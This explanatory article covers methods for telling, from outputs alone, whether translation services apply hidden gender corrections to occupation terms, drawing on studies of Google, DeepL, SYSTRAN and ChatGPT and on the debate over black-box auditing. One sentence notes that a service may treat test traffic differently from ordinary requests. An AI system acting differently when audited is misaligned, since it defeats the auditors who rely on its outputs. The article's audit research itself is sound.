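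A publicly announced feature can produce the same pattern as a hidden word list. Lardelli, Dill and colleagues (2024), in *Sparks of Fairness*, found that Google's website translated "settler" into German as both *Siedler* and *Siedlerin*, but offered the synonyms *der Ansiedler* and *der Kolonist* only in the masculine. Google openly presented the pair as gender-specific translations. When the researchers entered terms with "the" in front, they got only one translation, so adding an article can affect whether the feature appears.

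Google's 2018 and 2020 announcements did not include German, so even a feature visible to any user can reach a language pair that those announcements did not mention.

### Why DeepL's German plurals are more often gender-fair

DeepL's German translations differ greatly between singular and plural terms. Lardelli and colleagues selected 115 terms for people from a community dictionary of gender-fair German, meaning wording that either avoids gender or names more than one. They translated the terms into English and added the plurals. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they entered them on DeepL's website and recorded every German translation it offered, including the alternatives.

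| DeepL's German translations | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 285 | 279 |
| Feminine | 79 | 9 |
| Both genders named | 6 | 45 |
| Gender-neutral | 17 | 62 |
| Wrong | 44 | 20 |
| Total | 431 | 415 |

Gender-fair translations made up 5% of the total in the singular and 26% in the plural. The masculine share was about 66% in both, so gender-fair forms in the plural mainly replaced feminine forms and errors. The higher gender-fair share alone is therefore not enough to infer a rule for plurals.

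German grammar explains part of the difference. Nouns formed from participles, such as *die Vorsitzenden* ("the chairpersons"), have one plural form for all genders, while in the singular the article shows the gender. The researchers counted 22 of these. Without them, the gender-fair share in the plural would still be 85 out of 393, or 22%, so they don't explain most of the difference.

DeepL offered *die Kolleginnen und Kollegen* ("the female and male colleagues") for "the colleagues". Lardelli and colleagues think the most likely explanation is ordinary German usage. The phrase is a standard way to address a group in German. Organisations in German-speaking countries have had gender-fair language policies for years, and writers apply them especially to plurals. A model trained on such texts would learn the phrase without any instruction about gender.

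The forms DeepL used also look more like they were learned from older texts than set by a rule. DeepL most often put a capital I inside the word, as in *MinisterInnen*, but sometimes separated the endings with a slash, as in *Blogger/innen*, or named both genders in full. Writers have largely replaced the capital I with the gender star, an asterisk before the feminine ending, which is not among the forms the researchers list. A provider that wrote a rule in 2023 is unlikely to have chosen three competing spellings and left out the most current one.

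Microsoft's translations provide weaker support. In a pilot with 20 of the terms, the gender-fair share on Bing rose from 3 of 32 translations in the singular to 8 of 37 in the plural. DeepL's rose from 3 of 76 to 23 of 72. The numbers for Bing are small, but a rise at both companies is easier to explain by the German language than by two separate rules. Google offered almost no gender-fair forms, with 2 of 52 in the singular and 1 of 26 in the plural.

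Nobody seems to have tested the usage explanation directly. A researcher could count how often each noun appears in gender-fair form in a large collection of German texts, then check whether DeepL offers such forms more often for nouns where they are more common. If two nouns appeared in gender-fair form equally often but DeepL offered such forms for only one, that noun would be worth checking for special treatment. It would also be useful to compare DeepL's alternatives with an open model's list of candidate translations, because the alternatives are also candidates and do not show which translation DeepL ranks first.

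### Trying the test on a known correction

Finding no corrections is reassuring only if the test would have detected real ones. The tester can check this by adding gender-correction rules for five occupations to a control model and running the whole procedure on its output. If the procedure detects only two of the five, finding none in a commercial service is weak evidence that there are none.

Some deliberate corrections may be easy to miss. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) compared the open model OPUS-MT with a version that researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. For one sentence about a mechanic whom the context identifies as a woman, feminine translations rose from 72 to 128 out of 128 in Ukrainian, but only from 43 to 55 in Spanish. If the translations are independent, the Spanish rise gives a *z* of about 1.5, too small to rule out chance.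 A tester who looked only at Spanish would probably have reported no correction.

A correction can also have the opposite of its intended effect on some sentences. Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) tried two methods on English-to-Ukrainian translations of sentences about occupations. Gender tags led to masculine forms for too many women. Having a language model correct the finished translation worked better and brought the share of feminine forms close to that in the English. Their sentences included people whose gender the English states, so the results do not carry over directly to gender-ambiguous sources, but they suggest that a tester should look for occupation terms translated with unusually many masculine forms as well as those with unusually many feminine forms.

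### Reports about named occupation terms

No published study appears to have isolated a hidden correction to a particular occupation term. Several studies report results for individual occupations, but none combines control models, synonyms and a statistical adjustment for the number of terms tested.

*Gender bias in machine learning* comes closest to comparing services. It found that Google Translate, ChatGPT and DeepL all made managers, legislators, lawyers, university professors and engineers masculine in French and Greek, and nursery teachers, cashier clerks, secretaries and cleaners feminine. The three services agreed on all nine terms, so no term stands out as treated differently by one service. The shared pattern probably reflects similar training texts.

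Other reports describe patterns without testing for a correction. Oprea (2025), in *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, translated 175 sentences into five languages and found masculine defaults in both systems, but ruled out conclusions about how the systems are designed. AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* (2020) covered 11 occupations in 440 translation pairs, and Google attributed the results to translating through English.

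*ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) reports ten days of tests in which ChatGPT translated simple Bengali sentences about 50 occupations into English. ChatGPT used "he" every day for 29 of the occupations, including doctor, engineer and plumber, and "she" every day for 11, including nurse and hairdresser. Oddly, it used "he/she" every day for lawyer, administrator, officer, specialist, hygienist and paralegal.

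Chance is a poor explanation for ChatGPT using "he/she" ten days in a row for six of the 50 occupations. If it had used "he/she" for an occupation half the time, independently each day, the probability of ten in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. ChatGPT evidently tended to use "he/she" with these six words.

But the choice of words makes a deliberate list unlikely. Doctor, engineer and nurse are the standard examples in research on gender bias, and a company that wanted to correct a few occupations would presumably have started with them, not with "hygienist" and "specialist". More plausibly, ChatGPT had learned to write "he/she" in certain kinds of text, and these words resembled the ones in those texts, but Ghosh and Caliskan's data cannot confirm this.

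A follow-up could have used synonyms to narrow down the explanation. Bengali has two common words for a lawyer, *ukil* and *ainjibi*. If only one had produced "he/she", the preference would have depended on the Bengali word, whether through a rule or the training text. If both had, it would more likely have been tied to the English word "lawyer" or to the occupation itself. Each sentence should also be translated in a new chat, because Smacchia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 carried a gender over from earlier sentences in the same conversation.

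## Telling a hidden correction from retraining, model replacement and chance

In the invented example above, a service made most lawyers feminine and most attorneys masculine. A post-processing rule for the word "lawyer" would explain that, but so might several things providers do for other reasons. The tester should first reread the raw translations to rule out a labelling error, the most likely source of DeepL's apparent change of pronouns in 2023. If the pattern remains, the tester has six possible causes to compare.

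### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Synonyms of the affected term | Wording elsewhere in the sentence | Other language pairs | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-processing rule | Stay the same unless the rule covers them | Stays the same, sometimes with agreement errors | Stay the same unless they have their own rule or pass through the affected pair | Complete from one request to the next |
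| Fine-tuning on balanced data | Shift too, usually by less | Changes slightly in some sentences | Shift if they share the model | Sudden at release, then stable |
| Ordinary retraining | Shift in either direction | Changes in many sentences, including those that mention nobody | Shift if they share the model | Sudden at each release |
| Replacement of the whole model | Shift in either direction, some by a lot | Changes extensively | Change in groups as the provider extends the new model | Sudden, on different dates for different access routes |
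| Translation through English | Behave alike if they have the same English translation | Closely matches a two-step translation through English | Show the same pattern in most pairs without English | No change unless one of the two steps changes |
| Sampling noise | No consistent pattern | Also varies between repeats | No consistent pattern | Disappears in a new round |

The wording column works because a model's choice of one word affects the words after it, while a simple rule's edit does not. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, give the example "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty". Their English-to-German model made the developer masculine (*den Entwickler*) and then translated "she" as *er* ("he"). If a rule had afterwards changed the noun to *die Entwicklerin*, the *er*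 might have remained and no longer matched the noun. Such a mismatch is only a hint of editing. Stanovsky and colleagues show a translation with a masculine baker and a mismatched pronoun, and nothing suggests that a rule produced it.

The tester can also add an adjective associated with the opposite gender to both the suspicious term and a synonym. Adjectives like "pretty" can change the gender in a model's translation, but they would have no effect if a rule fixed the gender of "doctor". If the gender changes for the synonym but not for the suspicious term, a rule becomes more likely. The test is useful only where the adjective changes the gender in a control model's translation.

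Replacement of the whole model should be the easiest cause to recognise, because it would change the translations of sentences unrelated to gender, such as those about the weather, as well as sentences about lawyers. Google Cloud's documentation page *Translate text* describes the company's Translation LLM as "far more likely to significantly rewrite a sentence" than other translation models.

Providers also tend to replace models piecemeal. According to Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations*, the app's "Advanced" mode, which uses Google's Gemini language model, at first covered only the English-French and English-Spanish pairs. Phrase's *Weekly Release Notes* (2026) record that the Google engine available through Phrase, a translation platform, moved to Google's latest model in July. A tester who collected translations through Phrase could have seen a change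 that month even if Google's own website had not changed.

How quickly translations change mainly helps separate noise from the other causes. It does less to distinguish retraining, fine-tuning and new rules from one another, because all three reach users when the provider releases an update. A gradual shift may come from a staged release, where the provider sends a growing share of requests to the new version. Each probe would then alternate between an old and a new translation, with the new one appearing more often each day.

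### A pattern that came from English

In 2020 AlgorithmWatch used Google Translate to translate the masculine and feminine forms of 11 occupations between German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French. Testing all 20 language directions gave 440 translations. Google got 182 of them wrong, or 41%, and had marked 68 of those as "verified", a label for translations that volunteers had approved.

Most of the errors turned women into men. *Die Präsidentin* (the female president) became *il presidente* in Italian, although *la presidente* was available. A setting that made job titles masculine could explain this error, but not the French translation of *der Krankenpfleger* (the male nurse) as the feminine *l'infirmière*.

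Google's explanation was "bridging". When the service lacked enough text in both languages of a pair, it translated the source into English and then into the target language. *Die Präsidentin* becomes "the president", which doesn't mark gender, so the second step has to assign one, usually masculine for presidents and feminine for nurses.

AlgorithmWatch's other results mostly fit bridging through English. Terms for shop assistants were translated correctly most often, 33 times out of 40, and the English words "salesman" and "saleswoman" could have preserved the gender. The Polish *kierowniczka* (female director) stayed feminine in all four target languages, while the equivalent words from the other four languages became masculine. Bridging can explain this only if the Polish word was translated into an English word that marks gender, such as "manageress", but the article does not give the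 English.

The most convincing evidence for bridging is a translation unrelated to gender. Google translated the French *le chef* (the boss) into German as *der Führer*, a word strongly associated with the Nazi era. A gender correction would not explain this. According to Google, the system translated *le chef* into English as "leader", then "leader" into German as *Führer*.

These sources stated the person's gender, but bridging also matters for gender-ambiguous sources. If a service translates Finnish into French through English, the English translation of *Hän on lääkäri* needs a pronoun, usually a gendered one, and the French may keep that gender. A correction to the English-to-French step could therefore appear in translations from Finnish, German and Polish on the same day. A tester who treated these as three findings would count one change three times.

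### Does Google still translate through English?

*How GT Pivots through English*, from the site Teach You Backwards, describes a black-box test that anyone can repeat. The tester translates a text directly from one language into another, then translates the original into English and the English into the second language, and compares the two results. In 2019 the two German versions of a French text were almost the same, but the site could not explain why the last sentence differed.

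The two German versions also shared a mistake with Google's English translation. The French text meant we are now more aware that we should tell our daughters they can become what they want. All three translations reversed this meaning; the English had "we know better than to say to our girls". The site reports similar results for dozens of language pairs and lists Catalan–Spanish, Czech–Slovak and Korean–Japanese as exceptions.

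A site tested Microsoft's Bing Translator by entering a nonsense word as Arabic. Bing invented an English sentence about a government policy of "de-arrest". When the site chose another target language, Bing returned a translation of the same invented policy. Two independent systems would be unlikely to invent the same policy.

More recent evidence on Google is indirect. Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, translated 288 German sentences in which both the noun and a pronoun gave the person's gender. Google kept the right gender in 66.8% of the Spanish translations, 64.2% of the French and 52.0% of the Italian. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, kept it in 95.8% of the Spanish translations, so the gender could be recovered from the sentences. Translating through English would be expected to lose a stated gender this often, but Kappl did not test whether Google did so, and a direct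 model trained on skewed text could make the same errors. The true figures may also be somewhat higher, because the scoring software counted a translation as wrong whenever it could not determine the gender.

Google's documents only partly answer the question. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes* state that its Translation LLM has accepted pairs in which neither language is English since February 2025. This describes which requests developers can send, and the notes contain no similar entry for the older neural model. *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced Gemini translation in December 2025 for the website and apps in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 languages. It does not mention pairs without English.

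A post on the Japanese technology blog Jetstream, *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (石井, 2026), reports that text translation outside those two countries had stayed on the classic system for longer. In mid-September 2026 the Android app in Japan began to offer a choice between "Advanced" and "Classic", but 石井 had not found the option on the website or on iOS.

Google therefore probably still translates some pairs through English, at least on the older model. Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, puts the number of languages at about 250, which makes roughly 62,000 directions. Most of them cannot have much bilingual text, which gives Google a reason to go through English. But a multilingual model can learn to translate directly without such text, so the number of directions doesn't prove that Google uses English as a middle step. A tester should run the two-step comparison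 for the exact pair and access route, on the same day as the probes.

### What fine-tuning on 388 sentences did

Published experiments on open models show how deliberate corrections change outputs. Saunders and Byrne's 2020 study is old for this field, but it separates the effects unusually well. Saunders and Byrne wrote 388 sentences covering 194 professions, such as "The engineer finished her work" and "The engineer finished his work". They then trained already trained translation models further on these sentences, which took minutes on a single graphics processor.

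They measured gender accuracy on WinoMT, whose sentences indicate the person's gender. They also measured BLEU on ordinary text, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation.

| Version of the model | German: accuracy / BLEU | Spanish: accuracy / BLEU | Hebrew: accuracy / BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% / 42.7 | 49.6% / 27.8 | 51.3% / 23.8 |
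| Fine-tuned on gender-balanced text from the original data | 64.0% / 42.5 | 52.8% / 27.7 | 48.3% / 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the 388 sentences | 78.3% / 40.8 | 68.6% / 26.7 | 65.7% / 22.9 |
| Same, without any profession in the test | 71.2% / 40.6 | 64.1% / 26.5 | 56.5% / 23.1 |
| All 388 sentences, trained for longer | 85.3% / 36.5 | 72.4% / 25.3 | 72.6% / 22.5 |
| All 388 sentences, with a penalty for change | 74.2% / 42.2 | 67.8% / 27.2 | 65.2% / 23.3 |
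| Original output, rescored by the longer-trained model | 81.7% / 42.5 | 68.4% / 27.7 | 63.8% / 23.6 |

In one version of their fine-tuning data, Saunders and Byrne replaced every profession that appears in WinoMT with sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work". About 61% of the gain in German remained, 76% in Spanish and 36% in Hebrew. This supports the table's prediction about synonyms, because it shows that fine-tuning also affects words that are not in the new examples, though unevenly across languages.

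Side effects depend on how the provider trains. The longer-trained German model lost 6.2 BLEU points, which a tester would probably notice as changed wording in ordinary sentences. The penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, kept the loss to about half a point. It replaces the usual training loss *L* with

*L*′ = *L* + λ Σ *F*ⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

where θⱼ⁰ is a parameter's value in the original model, θⱼ is its new value, *F*ⱼ estimates how much the parameter matters for ordinary translation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can change its unimportant parameters freely but pays for changing the important ones. A provider that used it could correct gender while leaving few other traces. Two models with equal BLEU scores may still word many sentences differently, so a tester should compare the old and new translations directly.

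Saunders and Byrne also tried a weaker treatment, gender-balanced text. They took training sentences with gendered words, swapped the genders, had the original model translate the swapped sentences, and trained on both sets. Accuracy rose by about four points in German and fell by three in Hebrew. Someone testing only the Hebrew model would not have detected the attempt to reduce its bias.

### Rescoring, including the output of commercial services

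The correction in the last row of the table combines predictions from the first two rows. The original model translates the sentence, a program lists every version of that translation with different gender endings, and the fine-tuned model picks the version it considers most probable. Only gendered forms can change, as with a simple rule. But because a trained model makes the choice, synonyms should shift together, as they would after fine-tuning.

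Saunders and Byrne did not need access to the original model, so they could apply the method to translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and SYSTRAN for their 2019 paper. Google's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 80.0% in German, from 53.1% to 68.9% in Spanish and from 53.7% to 64.6% in Hebrew. The other systems also improved in all three languages.

In German, the four systems' scores ranged from 48.6% to 74.1% before rescoring. The range narrowed to 78.4% to 82.0% afterward because the same outside model chose the gender for all of them. If a service's gender choices suddenly came to resemble those of an unrelated service while its wording stayed distinct, a shared correction step could explain it. These translations are more than seven years old and are not evidence of how any of the four services behaves today.

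### Gender tags and language-model correction in Ukrainian

*Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models* (Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica, 2026) compared two other interventions on the open models mBART and OPUS-MT. The test used 81 professions in ten sentence patterns. Two patterns named a woman, Anne, two named a man, Tom, and six were gender-ambiguous, so 20% of the English sentences were about a woman.

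For the first intervention, the researchers put a female, male or neutral tag before each of 1,287 sentences and trained the models further on the tagged sentences. For the second, they gave the finished translation to Lapa, a Ukrainian language model, and asked it to put the occupation in the right gender without changing the sentence's structure.

| Result | mBART: original / tags / Lapa | OPUS-MT: original / tags / Lapa |
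|---|---|---|
| "Anne is a …", feminine | 42.0% / 8.6% / 82.7% | 13.6% / 19.8% / 79.0% |
| "Anne is an experienced …", feminine | 58.0% / 0.0% / 70.4% | 37.0% / 4.9% / 58.0% |
| "I used to work as a …", masculine | 96.3% / 97.5% / 96.3% | 79.0% / 93.8% / 79.0% |
| "The … called me today", masculine | 91.4% / 84.0% / 85.2% | 88.9% / 92.6% / 82.7% |
| BLEU | 48.7 / 22.2 / 63.9 | 42.3 / 28.5 / 47.2 |

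With the tags, the share of feminine translations fell from 15.4% to 5.4%, and mBART no longer produced any feminine translations of "Anne is an experienced …". With OPUS-MT, the masculine share for the ambiguous "I used to work as a …" rose by 15 points. A tester who saw these outputs would have reported a stronger masculine default and would have been unlikely to suspect bias mitigation. The fall in BLEU shows that wording also changed widely. The extra training may have caused part of both effects, which cannot be ruled out because the study has no version trained on the same sentences without tags.

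Lapa raised the feminine share to 22.9%, close to the 20% of sentences about Anne, but the match is partly a coincidence. The accuracy figures imply that 235 of the 324 translations about Anne were feminine. These make up only 14.5% of all translations. If the 22.9% covers both models together, more than a third of the feminine translations came from sentences about Tom or about someone whose gender the English did not give.

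Some of Lapa's corrections were incomplete, with a feminine adjective beside a masculine occupation, which is the kind of agreement error the table predicts for editing after translation. The BLEU scores don't fit the table's prediction that such editing leaves most other wording unchanged. Lapa corrected the gender in only about 50 more of mBART's 810 sentences, far too few to raise BLEU by 15 points, so it almost certainly changed other words too. Ivanovs and colleagues cite an English-to-Spanish study in which GPT-4 fixed 80% of the gender problems but also made unnecessary changes. Widespread rewording therefore doesn't rule out correction after translation by a language model.

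### Calibrating the diagnosis on open models

Because of these exceptions, nobody should trust the table of predictions until someone has measured how often it leads to the right answer. The earlier check with five added rules measures whether a tester notices a correction, and this calibration would also measure whether the tester identifies its cause.

1. One person takes open models for a pair without English, such as Finnish into French, and prepares ten test cases for each of the six causes. Each case has a "before" and an "after" version.
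2. For a rule, the "after" version edits a few occupation words in the finished translation. For fine-tuning, it comes from further training on balanced sentences like Saunders and Byrne's. For retraining, the further training uses ordinary new text, and for replacement the person substitutes a different model.
3. For translation through English, both versions use two models in sequence. For noise, both are the same model with random sampling turned on.
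4. A second person, who doesn't know which case is which, runs the usual probes, synonyms and repeats on all 60 and names a cause for each.
5. They count the answers in a grid with the true causes as rows and the named causes as columns.

Guessing would get about ten of the 60 cases right. The grid is more useful than the total number correct because it shows which causes the tester confuses. A second set of cases should include rescoring, language-model correction and several changes at once, since a provider may well release a new model and a new rule on the same day.

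The results will apply only roughly to commercial services, whose systems are usually larger than the open ones and may use unpublished methods.

### How much a narrow substitution should change one's mind

A calibration supplies the numbers for a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a pattern appears when a given explanation is true with how often it appears when the explanation is false. Take the pattern in which one occupation term changes gender while its synonyms and the rest of the wording stay the same. Suppose that it appears in 8 of the 10 cases with a rule and in 4 of the 50 others. These numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio is

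(8/10) / (4/50) = 0.8 / 0.08 = 10

so the pattern is ten times as common with a rule as without one. To use the ratio, the tester multiplies the odds they gave the explanation beforehand. If they thought there was a 5% chance that the service had a rule for the term, the odds were 1 to 19. They are now 10 to 19, which is a probability of about 34%. The tester should take the idea of a rule much more seriously than before and should still think it more likely than not that there is none. Someone who started at 20% would end at 71%.

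With so few cases, the ratio is uncertain. If 6 of the 50 other cases had shown the pattern instead of 4, the ratio would be 6.7 and the first tester would end at 26%. The tester also cannot multiply in a second ratio for another check, such as the adjective check, because a service that passes one of these checks is likely to pass the other for the same reason. The calibration should measure the two checks together.

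The ratio also depends on which alternatives are realistic. Suppose that all four of the other cases came from the ten models fine-tuned on balanced data. The ratio against fine-tuning alone would be only 0.8 / 0.4, or 2, and none of the cases with retraining, replacement, English or noise would have shown the pattern. The pattern would then be good evidence that the provider had corrected gender in some way, but poor evidence that it had used a rule.

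## What outputs cannot show about a system's design

In the calibration example, a narrow change in one occupation term was only twice as likely with a post-processing rule as with fine-tuning on balanced data. A rule and a fine-tuned model can even give identical translations of every sentence a tester sends, in which case the outputs are not evidence for one over the other.

### A rule and a fine-tuned model that agree

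Suppose a Finnish-to-English service uses "he" for engineers and the provider wants "he or she". The provider could add a program that replaces "he" with "he or she" whenever the English translation contains "engineer". It could instead avoid an extra step after translation by training the model further on a few hundred Finnish sentences about engineers whose English versions use "he or she".

| Probe (invented example) | Model with word rule | Fine-tuned model |
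|---|---|---|
| *Hän on insinööri* | He or she is an engineer | He or she is an engineer |
| *Hän on kokenut insinööri* | He or she is an experienced engineer | He or she is an experienced engineer |
| *Hän on lääkäri* | He is a doctor | He is a doctor |
| *Hän on sairaanhoitaja* | She is a nurse | She is a nurse |

The tester needs a sentence on which the two designs should differ, because repeating these four probes would not tell them apart, however often it was done. One such sentence is *Isäni on insinööri, ja hän on väsynyt* ("My father is an engineer, and he is tired"). The word rule would produce "My father is an engineer, and he or she is tired". The fine-tuned model would probably use "he", because its output depends on the context, including "father".

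If the service returns "he", the tester can rule out that word rule, but the provider may have written a better one that makes an exception for sentences with "father" or "brother". If the service returns "he or she", fine-tuning is still possible, because a model trained on too few examples may have learned to write "he or she" whenever an engineer appears. Either result rules out one version of a design but not every version.

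More probes cannot prove which design a translation service uses. In principle, a table listing every test sentence with its translation could produce any set of results, and a large enough neural network could learn to reproduce them. No finite set of outputs can therefore exclude every possible rule or every possible model. Probes can make a design implausible, for instance if a rule would need 40 exceptions to fit the results. That judgement depends partly on what engineers are likely to build, which the tester has to learn from other sources.

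Probes are much better at establishing what a system does than how it was designed. Suppose the tester predicts that every gender-ambiguous sentence about an engineer will get "he or she", draws 300 such sentences at random from a large collection, and finds no exceptions. If exceptions made up 1% of the collection, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can reasonably say that the service behaves as if it had the rule in at least about 99% of such sentences, but the result doesn't show that the service actually contains the rule.

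Real systems with very different designs can also perform alike. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Crego, Kim et al., 2016) compares several ways of translating technical English into Korean. In one, a rule-based engine produced a draft and a neural network corrected it, using the English source as well. In another, a neural network did the whole translation. By the end of training, the two systems had about the same BLEU scores. Their translations may still have differed, but no one could have told from the scores alone which system contained a rule-based engine.

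### From SYSTRAN's scores to SYSTRAN's design

Kappl made this kind of inference in the study of German sentences described earlier. SYSTRAN, which sold rule-based translation software long before neural networks, kept the right gender in 94.1% of the German-to-Spanish translations. Kappl describes SYSTRAN as a hybrid of rule-based and statistical translation and suggests that fixed grammatical rules might reduce gender bias in translation from German into Romance languages. Kappl and Philine Kowol had already suggested something similar about hybrid systems in a 2024 conference abstract.

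The table gives the share of sentences in which each system kept the gender. The last column shows whether *SYSTRAN Languages*, a software reseller's undated list, includes the language as one that SYSTRAN pairs with German.

| German into | SYSTRAN | DeepL | GPT-4o-mini | Paired with German on the reseller's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.1% | 83.1% | 95.8% | Yes |
| French | 80.6% | 83.3% | 89.4% | Yes |
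| Italian | 70.9% | 61.9% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Arabic | 51.5% | Not available | 83.3% | No |
| Hebrew | 44.6% | Not available | 78.1% | No |
| Ukrainian | 38.2% | 54.7% | 69.6% | No |
| Russian | 37.0% | 42.3% | 55.4% | No |

GPT-4o-mini, a language model, did better than SYSTRAN in all seven languages, and DeepL did better in French, so high accuracy doesn't require hand-written grammar. SYSTRAN's nine-point lead over DeepL in Italian depends on the scoring. It shrank to one point, 82.2% to 81.2%, when Kappl left out the translations whose gender the software could not determine.

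In Arabic, Hebrew, Ukrainian and Russian, SYSTRAN had the lowest score of any system tested. Kappl suggests that the grammatical rules for these languages may be more complex and harder to implement. With that addition, the rules can explain both good and bad results, so no score in the table could have been evidence against this explanation.

SYSTRAN's own documents mostly describe a different architecture. A press release of 17 October 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Translation*, announced the launch of "Pure Neural Machine Translation" in more than 30 languages. Another company page, *Artificial Intelligence and deep neural networks applied to language processing*, contrasts this engine with statistical and rule-based ones and says that a single neural network models the entire translation process. *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (2017) describes a network that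 encodes the source sentence and then predicts the translation. SYSTRAN was still advertising a "Pure Neural Server" in April 2024, and its current owner, ChapsVision, referred to a "proprietary neural engine" in *Secure AI Translation* in July 2026.

Kappl's paper calls the SYSTRAN service it tested "hybrid" but cites no source for the label and does not name the product or version. CSA Research's *Neural MT Leaves the Lab for Beta and Third Party Assessment* reports that SYSTRAN planned to keep selling its hybrid of rules and statistics alongside its new neural engine. The tested service was probably neural, since SYSTRAN had been promoting neural translation for years, but a tester would need the product name or SYSTRAN's confirmation to be sure.

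A "neural" translation system can still contain hand-written parts. Crego and colleagues used an existing SYSTRAN module to replace names and numbers with placeholders before translation, and drew on the company's manually built dictionaries. The 2024 product page describes a "Coding Engine", which works out the inflected forms of terms that customers add to their own dictionaries. None of these documents describes a component that chooses the gender of an occupation.

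The reseller's list suggests another explanation for the scores. SYSTRAN did well in the three languages that the list pairs with German and badly in the four that it does not. The service may have translated those four through English and lost the gender in that step, as Google did with *die Präsidentin*. ChapsVision advertises 150 direct combinations for more than 60 languages. Sixty languages form 1,770 pairs, so most pairs cannot have a direct model.

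This explanation is also unproven. The list comes from a reseller, and Google and Microsoft scored about 65% in Hebrew even though they may also translate through English. A tester could check the explanation with the two-step comparison described earlier. Kappl recommends testing systems whose architecture and training data are known, which would be a better way to learn whether rules help.

### The argument over query access

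Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn about an AI system from queries alone. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit requires more than queries. An auditor who can only query a system cannot study an output filter separately from the model behind it, and the same is true of a post-processing rule for gender. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thought to test, and no finite number of queries can guarantee how the system will behave on other inputs without added assumptions.

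Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors two other kinds of access. "White-box" access lets an auditor examine the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documentation and internal test results. To illustrate white-box access, they describe a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Queries can only add examples in which it does not. An auditor would have stronger evidence that it does not if the model's internal activity did not even reveal whether a user is conservative or liberal.

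Google took nearly the opposite position while lobbying the European Union in 2021. Casper and colleagues report that the company claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. They call Google's claim unsubstantiated. The claim is more defensible for questions about performance, since an auditor can see directly from the translations whether a service uses masculine forms for engineers, but whether a rule causes this is a question about the code.

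In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that any meaningful audit needs at least output tests, mainly because other kinds of evidence can be less conclusive about behaviour. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on choices made during training, and so can the same training procedure or network design. An auditor who found plenty of female engineers in the training data would still not know which pronoun the service uses for an engineer. Outputs come from the finished system, but a service may treat test traffic differently from ordinary requests.

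Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. They write *f* for the system, seen purely as a way of turning inputs into outputs, and *g*(*f*) for a measure of how far it breaks a requirement. The system complies if *g*(*f*) is zero or less. For the invented "lawyer" and "attorney" results, a tester could use

*g*(*f*) = |*p*₁ − *p*₂| − η

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the masculine shares for the two words and η is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. The service made 4 of 20 lawyers and 19 of 20 attorneys masculine. With η at 0.1, the measured value is |0.2 − 0.95| − 0.1, or 0.65, so the service fails by a wide margin.

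Because *g* depends only on *f*, two designs that turn the same inputs into the same outputs always have the same value of *g*. A test based on *g* can examine the hypothesis that the service treats two words alike. To test the hypothesis that the service has no rule for "lawyer", the tester must also assume something about what services with and without such a rule would produce.

Outputs can be very informative when the tester can assume something about the system's design. Suppose the tester knows that the provider uses a word list and wants to find out which of 40 occupations are on it. There are 2⁴⁰ possible lists, or about 1.1 trillion, but one clear answer per occupation is enough to identify the right one. If the tester doesn't know that the provider uses a list, the same 40 answers show which occupations have unusual translations, but not whether a list exists.

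Independent tests can narrow the possibilities further, since two teams that write their own probes and labelling scripts are less likely to make the same mistake. In the DeepL case, a second team's count revealed the probable labelling error. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits also raise the chance of a false alarm, so testers should report every round, including those in which they found nothing.

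The tester's starting assumption determines who has the burden of proof. A provider has a reason to release evidence if the tester presumes that its service has a hidden correction, but not if the tester presumes that it has none. Cen and Alur give the example of a New York City law on hiring software, under which bias audits need enough data for a "statistically significant" result but may start from either presumption. They also point out that a significant result can only count against the starting assumption. A tester who finds no significant difference between "lawyer" and "attorney" has not shown that the service treats them alike.

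### Intention and concealment

Even a complete copy of the service's code might not show why the provider wrote it. A provider could add "he or she" for engineers to reduce bias, to match a large customer's house style or to settle one complaint, and the translations would be the same. It could also train a new model for speed, notice in testing that the model used feminine forms for engineers more often, and release it anyway. The provider would then have known about the change without intending it.

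Nor do outputs that show no improvement prove that nobody tried, as the gender tags in the Ukrainian experiment illustrate.

Cen and Alur favour black-box tests but accept this limit. They write that such tests cannot reveal developers' intentions, and note that intent is a factor in assigning blame under much of American law. Casper and colleagues would look for evidence of intent in training details and internal evaluation reports, which can show what developers chose to do and how they responded to known problems.

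A provider conceals a change only if it knows about the change and decides to keep it from users. An accidental change can become a concealed one if the provider later discovers it and chooses not to disclose it. Silence alone is weak evidence of that choice, so calling a change concealed requires further evidence, such as an internal message or a denial that the provider knew to be false.

### Evidence that would go further

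Each kind of additional evidence answers a different part of the question.

| Evidence | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | What the provider announced, and when | Changes that the provider left out |
| A specific confirmation from the provider | That a correction exists, roughly how it works and what it is for, if the statement is accurate | Languages and access routes that the statement omits |
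| Versioned models | Whether an old and a new model translate the same probes differently on the same day | Why the new model differs |
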